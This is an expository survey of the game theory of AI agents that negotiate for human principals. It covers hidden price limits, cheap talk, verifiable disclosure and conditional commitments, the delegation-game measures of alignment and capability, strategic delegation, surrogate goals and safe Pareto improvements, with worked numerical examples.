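The threshold for a sale was e + f with full information, and hidden limits thus raise it by a quarter of the price range. Suppose a seller's true floor is 40 and a buyer's ceiling is 70, but the seller tells its agent that the floor is 50 "to leave some room". If the seller had stated its true floor, there would have been a sale at 53.3 even with hidden limits. There would also have been a sale with the inflated floor if the limits had been open. The inflated floor and the secrecy together prevent a sale, because the agent adds its own margin to the one the seller already added.

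A platform that ran the exchange for profit would reduce the gains from trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the uniform case a broker earns most by allowing trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. This realises half the possible gains, and the broker keeps part of that half.

Competition greatly reduces how much traders misstate their limits. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams) shows that in a market with m traders on each side, the gap between a trader's bid and its true limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. Hidden limits are thus mainly a problem for agents that have few alternative partners, such as two firms renegotiating a contract.

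When agents can keep making offers, hidden preferences may delay a deal rather than prevent it. An agent with a lot to gain from a sale loses more by waiting, so willingness to wait is evidence that an agent has less to gain. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the parties gradually reveal their price limits this way, and they do so faster when they lose more from delay. Software agents that lose almost nothing by waiting might therefore haggle for longer, though each round would also waste less.

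### Why cheap talk stays vague

In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, even a small difference in interests makes the messages between two otherwise aligned agents coarse, so they reveal only roughly what the sender knows.

Suppose a retailer's agent knows how many units the retailer will need, and a supplier's agent decides how many to reserve. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The supplier wants the reserve to match demand. The retailer wants 10 more than demand, because empty shelves hurt it more than leftovers do. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred reserve. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is Crawford and Sobel's uniform-quadratic case with a bias of 0.1.

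If the supplier's agent believed every number, the retailer's agent would report 60 when demand was 50. The supplier's agent, knowing this, would subtract 10, and the retailer's agent would then have reason to add 20. The supplier's agent therefore can't rely on exact reports, but it may be able to rely on vaguer ones, because an agent that can say only "low" or "high" has to exaggerate by a lot or not at all.

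With two messages, let x be the demand at which "low" gives way to "high". The supplier's agent responds to "low" by reserving the average of the low range, x/2, and to "high" by reserving (100 + x)/2. At the cutoff, the retailer's preferred reserve, x + 10, must lie exactly halfway between these two amounts, or its agent would gain by shifting the cutoff:

x + 10 = ½ [x/2 + (100 + x)/2].

The solution is x = 30, or 0.3 on the unit scale, and the supplier's agent reserves 15 or 65. At most two messages can carry different information, because each range has to be 40 longer than the one below it. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 40 + 80 = 120, and only 100 is available. A bias of 1 would allow up to seven messages, while a bias of 25 or more would allow only a single uninformative one.

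This vagueness is inefficient. If demand is 35, the supplier's agent hears "high" and reserves 65. The supplier would have preferred 35 and the retailer 45, so 40 would have been better for both. Averaged over all levels of demand, both firms would do better if the retailer's agent reported demand exactly and the supplier's agent believed it. But the retailer's agent cannot credibly promise to report exactly. *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) notes that a sender in a cheap-talk model chooses its message after learning its private information and cannot bind itself beforehand.

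In a negotiation over price alone, the interests are further apart, and every seller wants to appear to have a high floor, as in the example with floors of 10 and 40. But talk works well when interests coincide. If both principals want the handover on Friday, neither agent has a reason to lie about it, so a Monday handover would be a failure of communication.

### Replacing talk with proof

Agents can announce a false floor, so the obvious remedy is to let them prove their floors. The unravelling argument, which Clifton credits to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), shows that the ability to prove private information can be enough to make agents reveal all of it.

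Suppose everyone knows that the buyer will pay up to 60, that the seller's floor is 10, 20, 30 or 40 with equal probability, and that the price is halfway between 60 and whatever the buyer's agent believes the floor to be. If no seller proves her floor, the buyer's agent assumes the average of 25 and pays 42.5. A seller with a floor of 40 does better by proving it, since she then gets 50. The average floor among the remaining sellers is 20, so they would get 40 by staying silent, and a seller with a floor of 30 proves hers to get 45. Only sellers with floors of 10 and 20 are left, and silence would now get them 37.5. A seller with a floor of 20 therefore proves hers to get 40, and the buyer's agent can infer that any seller who stays silent has a floor of 10.

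Unravelling stops if disclosure costs too much or if the buyer's agent can't tell whether a silent seller could have proved anything. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists both exceptions. Unravelling also depends on how the agents divide the surplus. Suppose the buyer's agent makes final offers and pays only 1 more than any floor it knows. A seller with a floor of 40 still gains 1 by proving it. But the best offer to the remaining silent sellers is then 31, which all of them accept. A seller with a floor of 10 would get only 11 if she proved it, so she stays silent, and the unravelling stops after one step.

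No sale is lost in that variant, but it shows why reservation values are awkward to disclose. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings of this kind, where full disclosure would let the other side take the whole surplus. It finds that, in some equilibria, the informed party can be worse off when it has evidence to present than when it has none.

An agent may also refuse to prove a fact about itself because the proof would reveal something else that its opponent could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which one country offers another a division of territory, and refusal means war. The second country knows whether its army is strong, and it also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it does not attack without knowing where the weak point is. Inspectors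 who verified the army's strength would also discover the weak point, so the second country refuses inspection even when its army is strong. If the first country thinks the army is sufficiently unlikely to be strong, it makes a low offer, which a strong country rejects, and they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid. A firm faces a similar choice if it can prove the lowest price it would accept only by showing accounts that also name its suppliers.

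If the country could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, the unravelling argument would apply again. Clifton warns that it may be hard to restrict disclosure so precisely.

### Disclosure with strings attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a stronger remedy, in which each agent commits to reveal its private information only to counterparts that have committed to reveal theirs and to carry out an agreed plan. It reveals nothing to anyone else and follows a punishment policy against them. In the bicycle example, the plan could be to trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's ceiling exceeds the seller's floor, and the punishment could be refusing to trade.

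They prove that this arrangement can support every achievable set of payoffs that gives each party at least what it could expect under punishment, including all the efficient ones. In the uniform case, the agents could realise the full 1/6 instead of 27/32 of it. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns agents that can lie about their valuations, because here an agent can withhold its valuation but cannot fake it.

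The commitments must avoid a circle in which each agent waits for the other to commit. Earlier work on "program equilibrium" avoided this by having each principal submit a program that reads the other's source code. The simplest version cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it doesn't cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead have each program simulate the other and cooperate if the other does. To stop the simulations from running forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. This makes it slightly exploitable, but they bound the gain from exploiting it at (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

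The practical conditions are much harder to meet. An agent has to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it, and sharing that code may reveal the private information it was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can inspect each other and send out only the agreed result. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent has refused to disclose, the environment deletes everything inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open how to build such commitments into neural networks, and they describe the required transparency as beyond the AI systems of the time.

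### Would more capable agents solve the problem?

On an optimistic view, advanced AI systems could prove their commitments and enforce their agreements in ways that people and states cannot. Clifton describes artificial general intelligences that let counterparts examine copies of them until no doubt remains about their commitments. Two such systems could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If this worked, neither hidden limits nor broken promises would have to cause conflict.

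Better strategic reasoning does not help by itself, since the 27/32 limit already assumes that both agents reason perfectly. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an early experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2017) in which a negotiating agent trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded for its results) failed to reach agreement with people more often than an agent trained to imitate human negotiators. In theory, agents can remove the loss if they can be inspected and can make binding conditional commitments, but these abilities need not improve at the same pace as strategic skill.

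Clifton takes the optimistic case seriously but gives several reasons to doubt that this ability will arrive in time. Systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine one another or redesign themselves. Even when redesign is possible, an agent that spends months becoming transparent may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Some limits may also be permanent. If an agent's willingness to fight depends on so many factors that only a computationally intensive simulation can reveal it, there is no short proof of that willingness, and a counterpart may be unable to tell whether it has seen everything. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that independently trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

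Incentives can prevent unconditional disclosure, as the weak-point example shows, but they are a weaker objection when agents can disclose conditionally and commit, because an efficient equilibrium then always exists. Clifton therefore attributes any remaining failure to disclose to infeasibility. This leaves the two sides disagreeing mainly about engineering and timing, and neither has estimates of how soon agents could verify each other. Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, agents may reach an inefficient outcome by committing to incompatible demands before they know each other's commitments.

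Clifton argues that a modest gain in credibility could even increase overall losses, because credible commitments also strengthen threats and agents might therefore threaten more often. He cites internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which outsiders cannot check from his account. The mechanism is plausible, but it is unknown how often the harm would exceed the benefit.

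## A formal model of agents that bargain for people

A negotiation can fail because of several faults at once. One agent may have the wrong objective, the other may pursue the right objective badly, and the two may miss a deal that both objectives favoured. The delegation-game model of Sourbut and colleagues measures these faults separately and puts an upper bound on the principals' loss from all of them combined.

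### One set of choices, two sets of payoffs

A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of the agents' choices is an outcome, which gives each agent a payoff based on its objective and each principal a payoff based on their preferences. The welfare of either group is its average payoff.

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Each car's objective assigns a value of 6 to the autobahn and 2 to the beachfront road. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces the value for each car by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. The passengers have different preferences.

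| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there too, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both cars take the autobahn and average 3. The maximal welfare, which is the highest average payoff in any outcome, is 4. The ideal welfare, which is what the cars would average if each could have its favourite outcome at once, is 6. They can't reach it because only one of them can be alone on the autobahn.

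The passengers average 2.5 in this equilibrium. It is inefficient because both passengers would prefer that the first car take the beachfront and the second the autobahn, which would raise their average to 5. By the cars' objectives, no other outcome in the table is better for both cars, though both would gain from a shared coin toss to decide which takes the autobahn, which is worth 4 to each.

Fixing only one fault may not be enough. If the cars cooperated perfectly according to their own objectives, they would take different roads. The two ways of doing this give the cars the same total payoff, but one gives the passengers an average of 5 and the other an average of 3. If the cars had their passengers' payoffs instead, both outcomes would be equilibria, because neither car could gain by switching roads alone.

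### The four measures

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control, which concerns each agent and its principal, from cooperation, which concerns the agents as a group. Each has a measure of alignment, which concerns preferences, and a measure of capability, which concerns how well the agents play. The four measures range from 0 to 1 and can take any combination of values.

Measuring alignment requires payoffs on a comparable scale. Doubling an agent's payoffs, or adding 10 to all of them, leaves its preferences unchanged. The model therefore subtracts a central value from each party's payoffs and divides the result by its overall size. Let vᵢ be agent i's rescaled payoffs and mᵢ the size used to divide them, and let Vᵢ and Mᵢ be the same quantities for its principal.

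Individual alignment is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's:

IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖Vᵢ − vᵢ‖.

The double bars denote a distance between two lists of payoffs. Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In the worked example, the distance is the largest gap at any outcome. The first car's rescaled payoffs, in the order of the table, are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, at the passenger's favourite outcome, so the first car's alignment is 1/3. The second car's alignment is 5/6.

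Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its objective, whether or not the objective is right. Agent i has capability ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ if, given what the others do, its choice gets it at least a fraction 1 − εᵢ of the way from its worst possible payoff to its best. A car that takes the autobahn 90% of the time has a capability of 0.9.

Collective alignment is the similarity among the agents' own objectives:

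CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/Σⱼmⱼ)‖μ − vᵢ‖.

Here μ is the sum of the agents' centred payoffs divided by the sum of their sizes, so it represents the preferences of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare. The cars score 1/3 and their passengers score 5/8 under the same formula, so the cars conflict more than the passengers do.

Collective capability is how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents secure. Let w★ be their maximal welfare, w₀ their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ their welfare in the worst approximate equilibrium that their individual capabilities allow. Then CC = δ if the agents achieve at least

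wₑ + δ(w★ − w₀).

For fully capable cars, w₀ and wₑ are both 3 and w★ is 4, so a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees the cars, though not their passengers, an average of 3.5. At that level, the passengers' average loss is at most 1.25 if the cars settle close to the outcome worth 5, but at least 2 if they settle close to the one worth 3.

By design, the measure does not depend on whether agents cooperate through messages, commitments or norms. Miscommunication between agents and an inability to make binding promises therefore both lower it, and the model cannot separate the two effects.

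### A limit on the principals' loss

The main theorem combines these measures. With capital W for the principals' welfare, it states that

W★ − W ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀)] + R.

The left side is the principals' loss, meaning the gap between the best average payoff available to them and the one they get. The right side has four parts:

- **Misalignment.** Each agent's misalignment counts in proportion to Mᵢ, the strength of its principal's preferences, and n is the number of principals. K is a constant that converts the overall distance between two payoff lists into the largest gap possible at one outcome. The 4 appears because the proof swaps the principal's payoffs for the agent's at two outcomes, the best one and the actual one, and because 1 − IAᵢ is only half the distance.
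- **Individual mistakes.** The term w₀ − wₑ is the welfare that the agents can lose by pursuing their own objectives imperfectly. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'.
- **Failed cooperation.** The term (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀) is the part of the gain from cooperation that the agents may leave unclaimed.
- **Calibration.** The remainder R appears when the agents weigh the parties differently from how the principals' welfare does. It disappears if the ratio rᵢ = Mᵢ/mᵢ is the same for every pair, or if all the agents have identical preferences.

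The limit can be loose, as it is in the car example. Misalignment contributes 7/3, individual mistakes contribute nothing, and the other two parts together contribute 4/3, for a total of about 3.67. The passengers actually lose 2.5, and they would lose only 3.5 under the worst outcome in the table, so the theorem rules out no outcome in this game. The limit also falls as agents become more capable, although greater capability can hurt a principal whose agent has the wrong objective, as when an agent over-optimises a proxy.

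Collective alignment (CA) separately bounds the gap between ideal and maximal welfare, which is at most (K/n)(1 − CA) Σᵢ mᵢ. For the cars, this bound is 2, which equals the actual gap between 6 and 4.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) derives a similar limit for a single principal whose agent spends a budget at fixed prices. If the agent's objective never differs from the principal's welfare by more than 3, the principal loses at most 6. The limit is again twice the difference because the proof substitutes the agent's objective for the principal's welfare at two points, the agent's choice and the principal's best option. No other agent reacts in this model, so the limit has no terms for failed cooperation.

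Both limits compare the result with the best available option, but a principal deciding whether to delegate may care more about what would happen without the agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes a box that is equally likely to contain −400, 25, 100 or 225. Alice would leave it shut, because its average value is −12.5. She could instead let Bob decide. He values money on a square-root scale, but he can rule out one of the four amounts before choosing. His decisions would earn Alice at least 10 on average, before any fee. Bob's information explains this gain better than his attitude to risk, which the paper credits, because an equally informed agent with Alice's preferences would earn her 29.

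### Perfect control can still end badly

Suppose two delivery firms share a loading bay, and each firm's agent either keeps to the timetable or jumps the queue. If both keep to it, each firm gains 99. If one jumps, its firm gains 100 and the other gets nothing. If both jump, each firm gains 1. Each agent has exactly its firm's preferences and always chooses what best satisfies them, so individual alignment and individual capability are both perfect. Each firm gains more if its agent jumps, whatever the other agent does, so both agents jump and the average gain is 1 instead of 99.

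This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Sourbut and colleagues use one to prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the ideal and worst payoffs. These firms need a way to bind both agents to the timetable, and making either agent more obedient would not help them.

Similar preferences don't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each claim a sum between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets 2 extra and the higher claimant loses 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good. But if one claims 100, the other does better by claiming 99. The first then does better by claiming 98, and so on down. In the only equilibrium, both claim 2, although both could have had 100. As the range of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and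 the relative loss approaches 100%.

Small mistakes can do similar damage. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C, and both get 100 if both choose A. Against an opponent that plays B, an agent gets 1 from A, 0.9 from B and nothing from C. An agent with a capability of 0.9 may choose B, and if both do, each gets only 0.9. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist, but they expect small mistakes to do much less damage in many games. Where every approximate equilibrium lies close to an exact one, small mistakes can cause only small losses.

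### Efficient deals with the wrong weights

If every agent shares its principal's preferences and the agents are fully capable, alone and together, the principals are certain to reach their Pareto frontier, but they may not get the highest average payoff.

Ana and Ben need a meeting time. A morning slot is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and an afternoon slot is worth 4 to Ana and 6 to Ben. Ana's agent uses her values, and Ben's agent uses his values multiplied by 3. Ben's agent still ranks every option and every gamble as Ben does, so it is perfectly aligned with him. But if the two agents maximise the sum of their own payoffs, the morning scores 10 + 6 = 16 and the afternoon scores 4 + 18 = 22. They choose the afternoon, which is worth an average of 5 to Ana and Ben, although the morning is worth an average of 6.

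The agents are poorly calibrated, meaning that their payoff scales are not in the same proportion to each other as their principals' scales are. Here the ratio rᵢ is 1 for Ana and 1/3 for Ben. Checking each agent separately against its principal cannot reveal the mismatch, because individual alignment ignores scale. In practice, the weights need not be written in code. Sourbut and colleagues suggest they could come from explicit instructions or from the rates at which the agents can exchange one good for another.

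The afternoon meeting is efficient, since moving it would make Ben worse off. It counts as a loss only if one accepts that Ana's 10 and Ben's 6 are on the same scale. Perrier has the same problem even with one principal, because the gap between an agent's objective and a principal's welfare has no definite size until both are on a common scale. The loss that the theorem limits therefore includes disagreement about distribution as well as waste that all principals would want to avoid.

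### Simulations with random games

Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games to test the measures between their extremes. They varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9, using 25 games of about ten outcomes each at every step. For each game, they calculated which outcomes were consistent with the chosen capabilities and averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes, without having any agents learn or negotiate.

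The principals did better as each measure rose, but collective alignment restricted how well they could do even when everything else was nearly ideal. The researchers concluded that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, probably because coordination is easy with so few outcomes. In further runs with up to 1,000 outcomes and different values for the fixed measures, each effect had the same direction, but the theorem's limits were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

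Agents with a value of 0.9 are better than they might sound. As measured here, individual alignment depends only on the correlation between the agent's and the principal's payoffs across outcomes, and 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. Unrelated preferences score about 0.29. The main runs therefore show what happens when one thing goes wrong among otherwise excellent agents.

In 100,000 simulated games used to examine calibration, some principals' groups lost welfare when the ratios rᵢ were unequal, even though their agents were perfectly aligned and cooperated perfectly.

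A second experiment used 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes each to test whether an observer could infer the four measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer can compare two payoffs at any outcome that occurs, but must know what else the agents could have achieved to judge their capability, and agents that always play at the same level may never reveal that.

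The researchers could at least derive upper limits when payoffs are non-negative and the agents have been observed acting both alone and together. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest observed welfare divided by the highest. Even if the cars had no collective capability, an observer might see averages of 3 and 4, and could conclude only that their collective capability is at most 0.75. Calculating this limit still requires the agents' own payoffs, and a firm that rents a language model to negotiate for it has no list of the model's payoffs.

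### What random one-shot games leave out

Unlike random payoffs, bargaining has one outcome, no deal, that matters far more than the others, and a mistake about where it ranks can determine whether an agent accepts a deal. For example, suppose the bicycle seller's agent has a floor of 55 instead of 40. Its individual alignment is 0.71 when its payoffs are compared with the seller's over no deal and every whole price from 41 to 59. If the comparison includes every price to the penny, the score rises to 0.97 because the misplaced outcome is now one among 2,000, even though the agent refuses the same deals. Weighting the no-deal outcome more heavily would help, and the model allows this, but the analyst would have to know in advance which outcomes matter.

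The simulations also covered only pure strategies, in which agents don't randomise, because nobody had a practical way to find every mixed approximate equilibrium of a large game. This excludes one of the main ways that bargaining fails. In the earlier example, where each agent could stay flexible or insist on a tough price, one agent insists and the other gives way in each pure equilibrium, and none of the gain is lost. But in a mixed equilibrium where each insists half the time, the sale fails in a quarter of cases and the average gain drops from 10 to 7.5. A simulation limited to pure strategies would put the gain in the worst equilibrium at 10 and show that the agents lose nothing by failing to cooperate.

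A one-shot game also has no offers, delay or learning about the other side. The model does not explicitly represent private information, so it cannot reproduce the loss that remains when objectives are honest but reservation values are hidden. Sourbut and colleagues list games with successive states, principals who act for themselves and better methods of inference as future work. Their model also takes the agents' objectives as given, so it does not cover principals who choose those objectives strategically.

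There appears to be no published test of the model on real negotiations, and later work has used different methods to study related problems. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) adds private information and lets the principal decide what to tell its agent. The agent turns each possible report into an action, such as a bid. The most a principal can gain by misreporting is the difference between its payoff from the best action that any report would produce and its payoff from the action that the honest report produces. Honesty is therefore optimal only if the honest report already leads the agent to choose the best of these actions for the principal.

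For example, suppose the best bid for an item worth 100 is 50, but a safety rule limits the agent to 40% of the reported value. A principal who reports 100 gets a bid of 40, while one who reports 125 gets the best bid of 50. Dube imposed this kind of cap on language models from five providers and found that, with every model, principals earned less from honest reports than from inflated ones.

This result measures one principal's gain when the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, not the joint loss if everyone inflates. But it shows a problem with treating individual alignment as a fixed property of an agent. A principal who learns how its agent responds can compensate for a bad rule by giving a false instruction, and an observer who took that instruction as the principal's true preference would measure alignment against the wrong preference.

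## Giving an agent a different objective on purpose

A principal can gain from using an agent whose preferences differ from its own. Other agents react to what they expect this agent to do, so changing its objective can lead them to act in ways that benefit the principal. Economists call this strategic delegation. Schelling pointed out the strategic value of such commitments in 1960. Vickers (1985) applied the idea to firms that leave decisions to managers, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which incentives competing owners would choose.

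### Two firms that reward sales

In the model, two firms sell the same product, and their owners care only about profit. Each owner first sets a formula for their manager's pay, which rewards α times profit plus (1 − α) times sales revenue. Both managers see both formulas and then decide how much to produce. The manager is the agent, and the formula is its objective.

Suppose the price falls by 1 for every extra unit the firms produce, and the highest price any customer would pay is 1 more than the cost of a unit. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the margin on each unit is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂).

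When both agents maximise profit, firm 1's best output is q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2 and firm 2's is q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold only if each firm produces 1/3. The margin is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

Now let only firm 1 reward sales. Profit is revenue minus cost, so the pay formula comes to revenue minus α times cost. The agent therefore behaves as if each unit cost less than it really does. Call the difference k. Firm 1's agent now chooses q₁ = (1 + k − q₂)/2, while the rival's agent still chooses q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations gives

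q₁ = (1 + 2k)/3, q₂ = (1 − k)/3, and a margin of (1 − k)/3.

Firm 1's true profit is (1 + 2k)(1 − k)/9, which is highest at k = 1/4. Firm 1 then produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, while its rival produces 1/4 and earns 1/16.

The rival's owner can do the same. With both distortions, firm 1's profit is (1 + 2k₁ − k₂)(1 − k₁ − k₂)/9, so its owner does best with k₁ = (1 − k₂)/4. Firm 2's owner faces the same problem, so both choose k₁ = k₂ = 1/5. Each firm then produces 2/5 at a margin of 1/5 and earns 2/25.

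| Who rewards sales | Total output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Firm 1 only | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| Both | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.320 |

The customers' gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. It rises at each step because output rises and the price falls. The last row is inefficient if only the two firms count, since both would prefer the first, but not if customers count too, since they would lose from a return to the first row. Either owner would lose by going back to rewarding only profit while the rival kept its distortion, earning 0.071 instead of 0.08.

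Firm 1's extra profit depends on the rival's agent seeing the new objective and cutting its output from 1/3 to 1/4. If the rival's agent can't see it, the rival keeps producing 1/3, and firm 1 produces 1/2 and earns 1/12, less than the original 1/9. The rival must also believe that the objective will last, because once the rival has cut its output to 1/4, firm 1's owner could secretly restore the profit objective and earn 9/64, or about 0.141. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and argue that repeated play would reveal the terms because firms seldom change them. This argument is weaker for software agents, because an owner can rewrite an agent's prompt between two sales.

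The result also depends on the market. If demand were known in advance, each owner could order an output of 1/3, which no rival could influence, and profits of 1/9 each would remain a possible equilibrium. Uncertain demand makes fixed orders unattractive to owners. The distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows. It reverses when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, because an agent charges more when its objective visibly gives less weight to sales, and the rival's agent then raises its price too. Both firms gain at their customers' expense.

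When both sides distort their agents' objectives, they can lose much more in bargaining than the two firms lose by rewarding sales. The firms give up 28% of their profit, but the bicycle's seller and buyer can lose the whole surplus if the seller overstates the minimum price and the buyer understates the maximum.

### Leaving a selfish preference out

An altered objective can also help both principals. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer treats an agent's preferences, beliefs and even identity as design choices. He asks, for instance, whether a network of self-driving cars should count as one agent or many, and whether each car should act for its own occupant. A designer can decide whether the cars share an objective separately from whether they share data.

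One of his examples resembles the traveller's dilemma. Two agents each provide part of a service at a quality between 0 and 100, in steps of 10. The overall quality is the lower of the two. Each principal receives the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 11 if the two qualities are equal. If they differ, the principal whose agent chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 22 and the other gets no bonus. If both agents choose 100, each principal receives 111. But here too, each agent can do better for its principal by slightly undercutting the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each principal 11.

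A designer could leave the bonus out of the agents' objectives. An agent that counts only overall quality gains nothing by going below 100, so two such agents can settle at 100 and earn 111 for each principal. Changing only one agent also helps a lot if the other agent knows that its counterpart will choose 100. The other agent then chooses 90, and the principals receive 90 and 112. If it doesn't know, it may still choose 0, and the principal with the altered agent receives nothing.

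### Surrogate goals

Some researchers want to alter agents' objectives so that failed threats do less harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it in 2017 under the name "surrogate goals". Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal, given to an agent, of preventing something that would not harm the principal. The agent responds to a threat to cause that thing exactly as it would to a threat against something the principal values. Suppose an extortionist threatens to delete a firm's database, which would cost the firm 100, unless it pays 30. The firm's agent pays 80% of the time, and the extortionist carries out the threat the other 20%. The firm's average loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44.

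The firm now makes its agent object just as strongly to the deletion of a file of random digits. If the extortionist threatens that file instead, the agent still pays 80% of the time, so the extortionist collects as much as before. But the firm loses nothing when the agent refuses, so its average loss falls to 24.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts surrogate goals with a commitment never to give in, which harms the other side. A surrogate goal also doesn't require the principal to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

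### Improvements that are safe for every principal

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalise the idea. They assume that principals trust their agents, whom they call representatives, to play well, but cannot put probabilities on what the agents will do. By default, each principal tells its agent to play the original game, Γ, as well as it can. The principals could instead agree on a changed game, Γˢ, with fewer actions or different objectives. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the agents reach in Γ, and u for the principals' true payoffs. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement if

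u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal, with certainty.

No principal may do worse than it would have by default, whatever the default outcome would have been, so a higher average would not be enough.

In the main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country sends a commission that can either demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

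| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. If both then make demands, they fight a war and each gets −3.

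The countries can instead forbid armies and tell their commissions to score a clash of unarmed demands as −3 each, although it is really worth 1 each. The commissions then face these scores:

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The proof that neither country loses needs two assumptions about how the commissions play:

- They never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The original game thus reduces to its two armed options.
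- They play two games with the same structure in the same way. The armed part of the original game and the new game have identical scores, so the commissions clash in the new game exactly when they would have gone to war in the old one.

Every outcome except war keeps its true payoffs, and war becomes a clash worth 1 to each country. For example, if the commissions randomise as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands a quarter of the time and war breaks out in 1 case in 16. The change then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The argument doesn't require assuming any probabilities.

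The false score of −3 is essential. If the countries only disarmed and let their commissions use the true payoffs, demanding would always be better than refraining, so each country would always get 1. War would be impossible, but a country that would otherwise have won the desert peacefully, for a payoff of 2, would get only 1.

Sometimes a single principal can make the change. For example, suppose two robots share a resource and must each choose between two projects. By default, robot 1 steals from the resource and robot 2 guards it tightly. Principal 1 can forbid theft, which makes allowing free access the best choice for robot 2. Principal 1 also tells robot 1 to score each result as if the theft had continued, so that the robots choose projects as before.

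| Projects of robots 1 and 2 | Principals' payoffs by default | Principals' payoffs after the change | Robot 1's score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

In every row, both principals gain even though robot 1's objective is wrong. Principal 1 could instead try to collect 5 by committing to project 2, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may resist coercion, out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation, and has no such reason to resist a change that benefits it.

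Requiring an improvement to be safe can rule out changes that would raise both principals' average payoffs. Suppose two agents will reach an outcome that gives their principals either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, with equal chances. Giving each principal 3 instead would raise both averages from 2 to 3, but it isn't a safe improvement, because one principal would otherwise have received 4.

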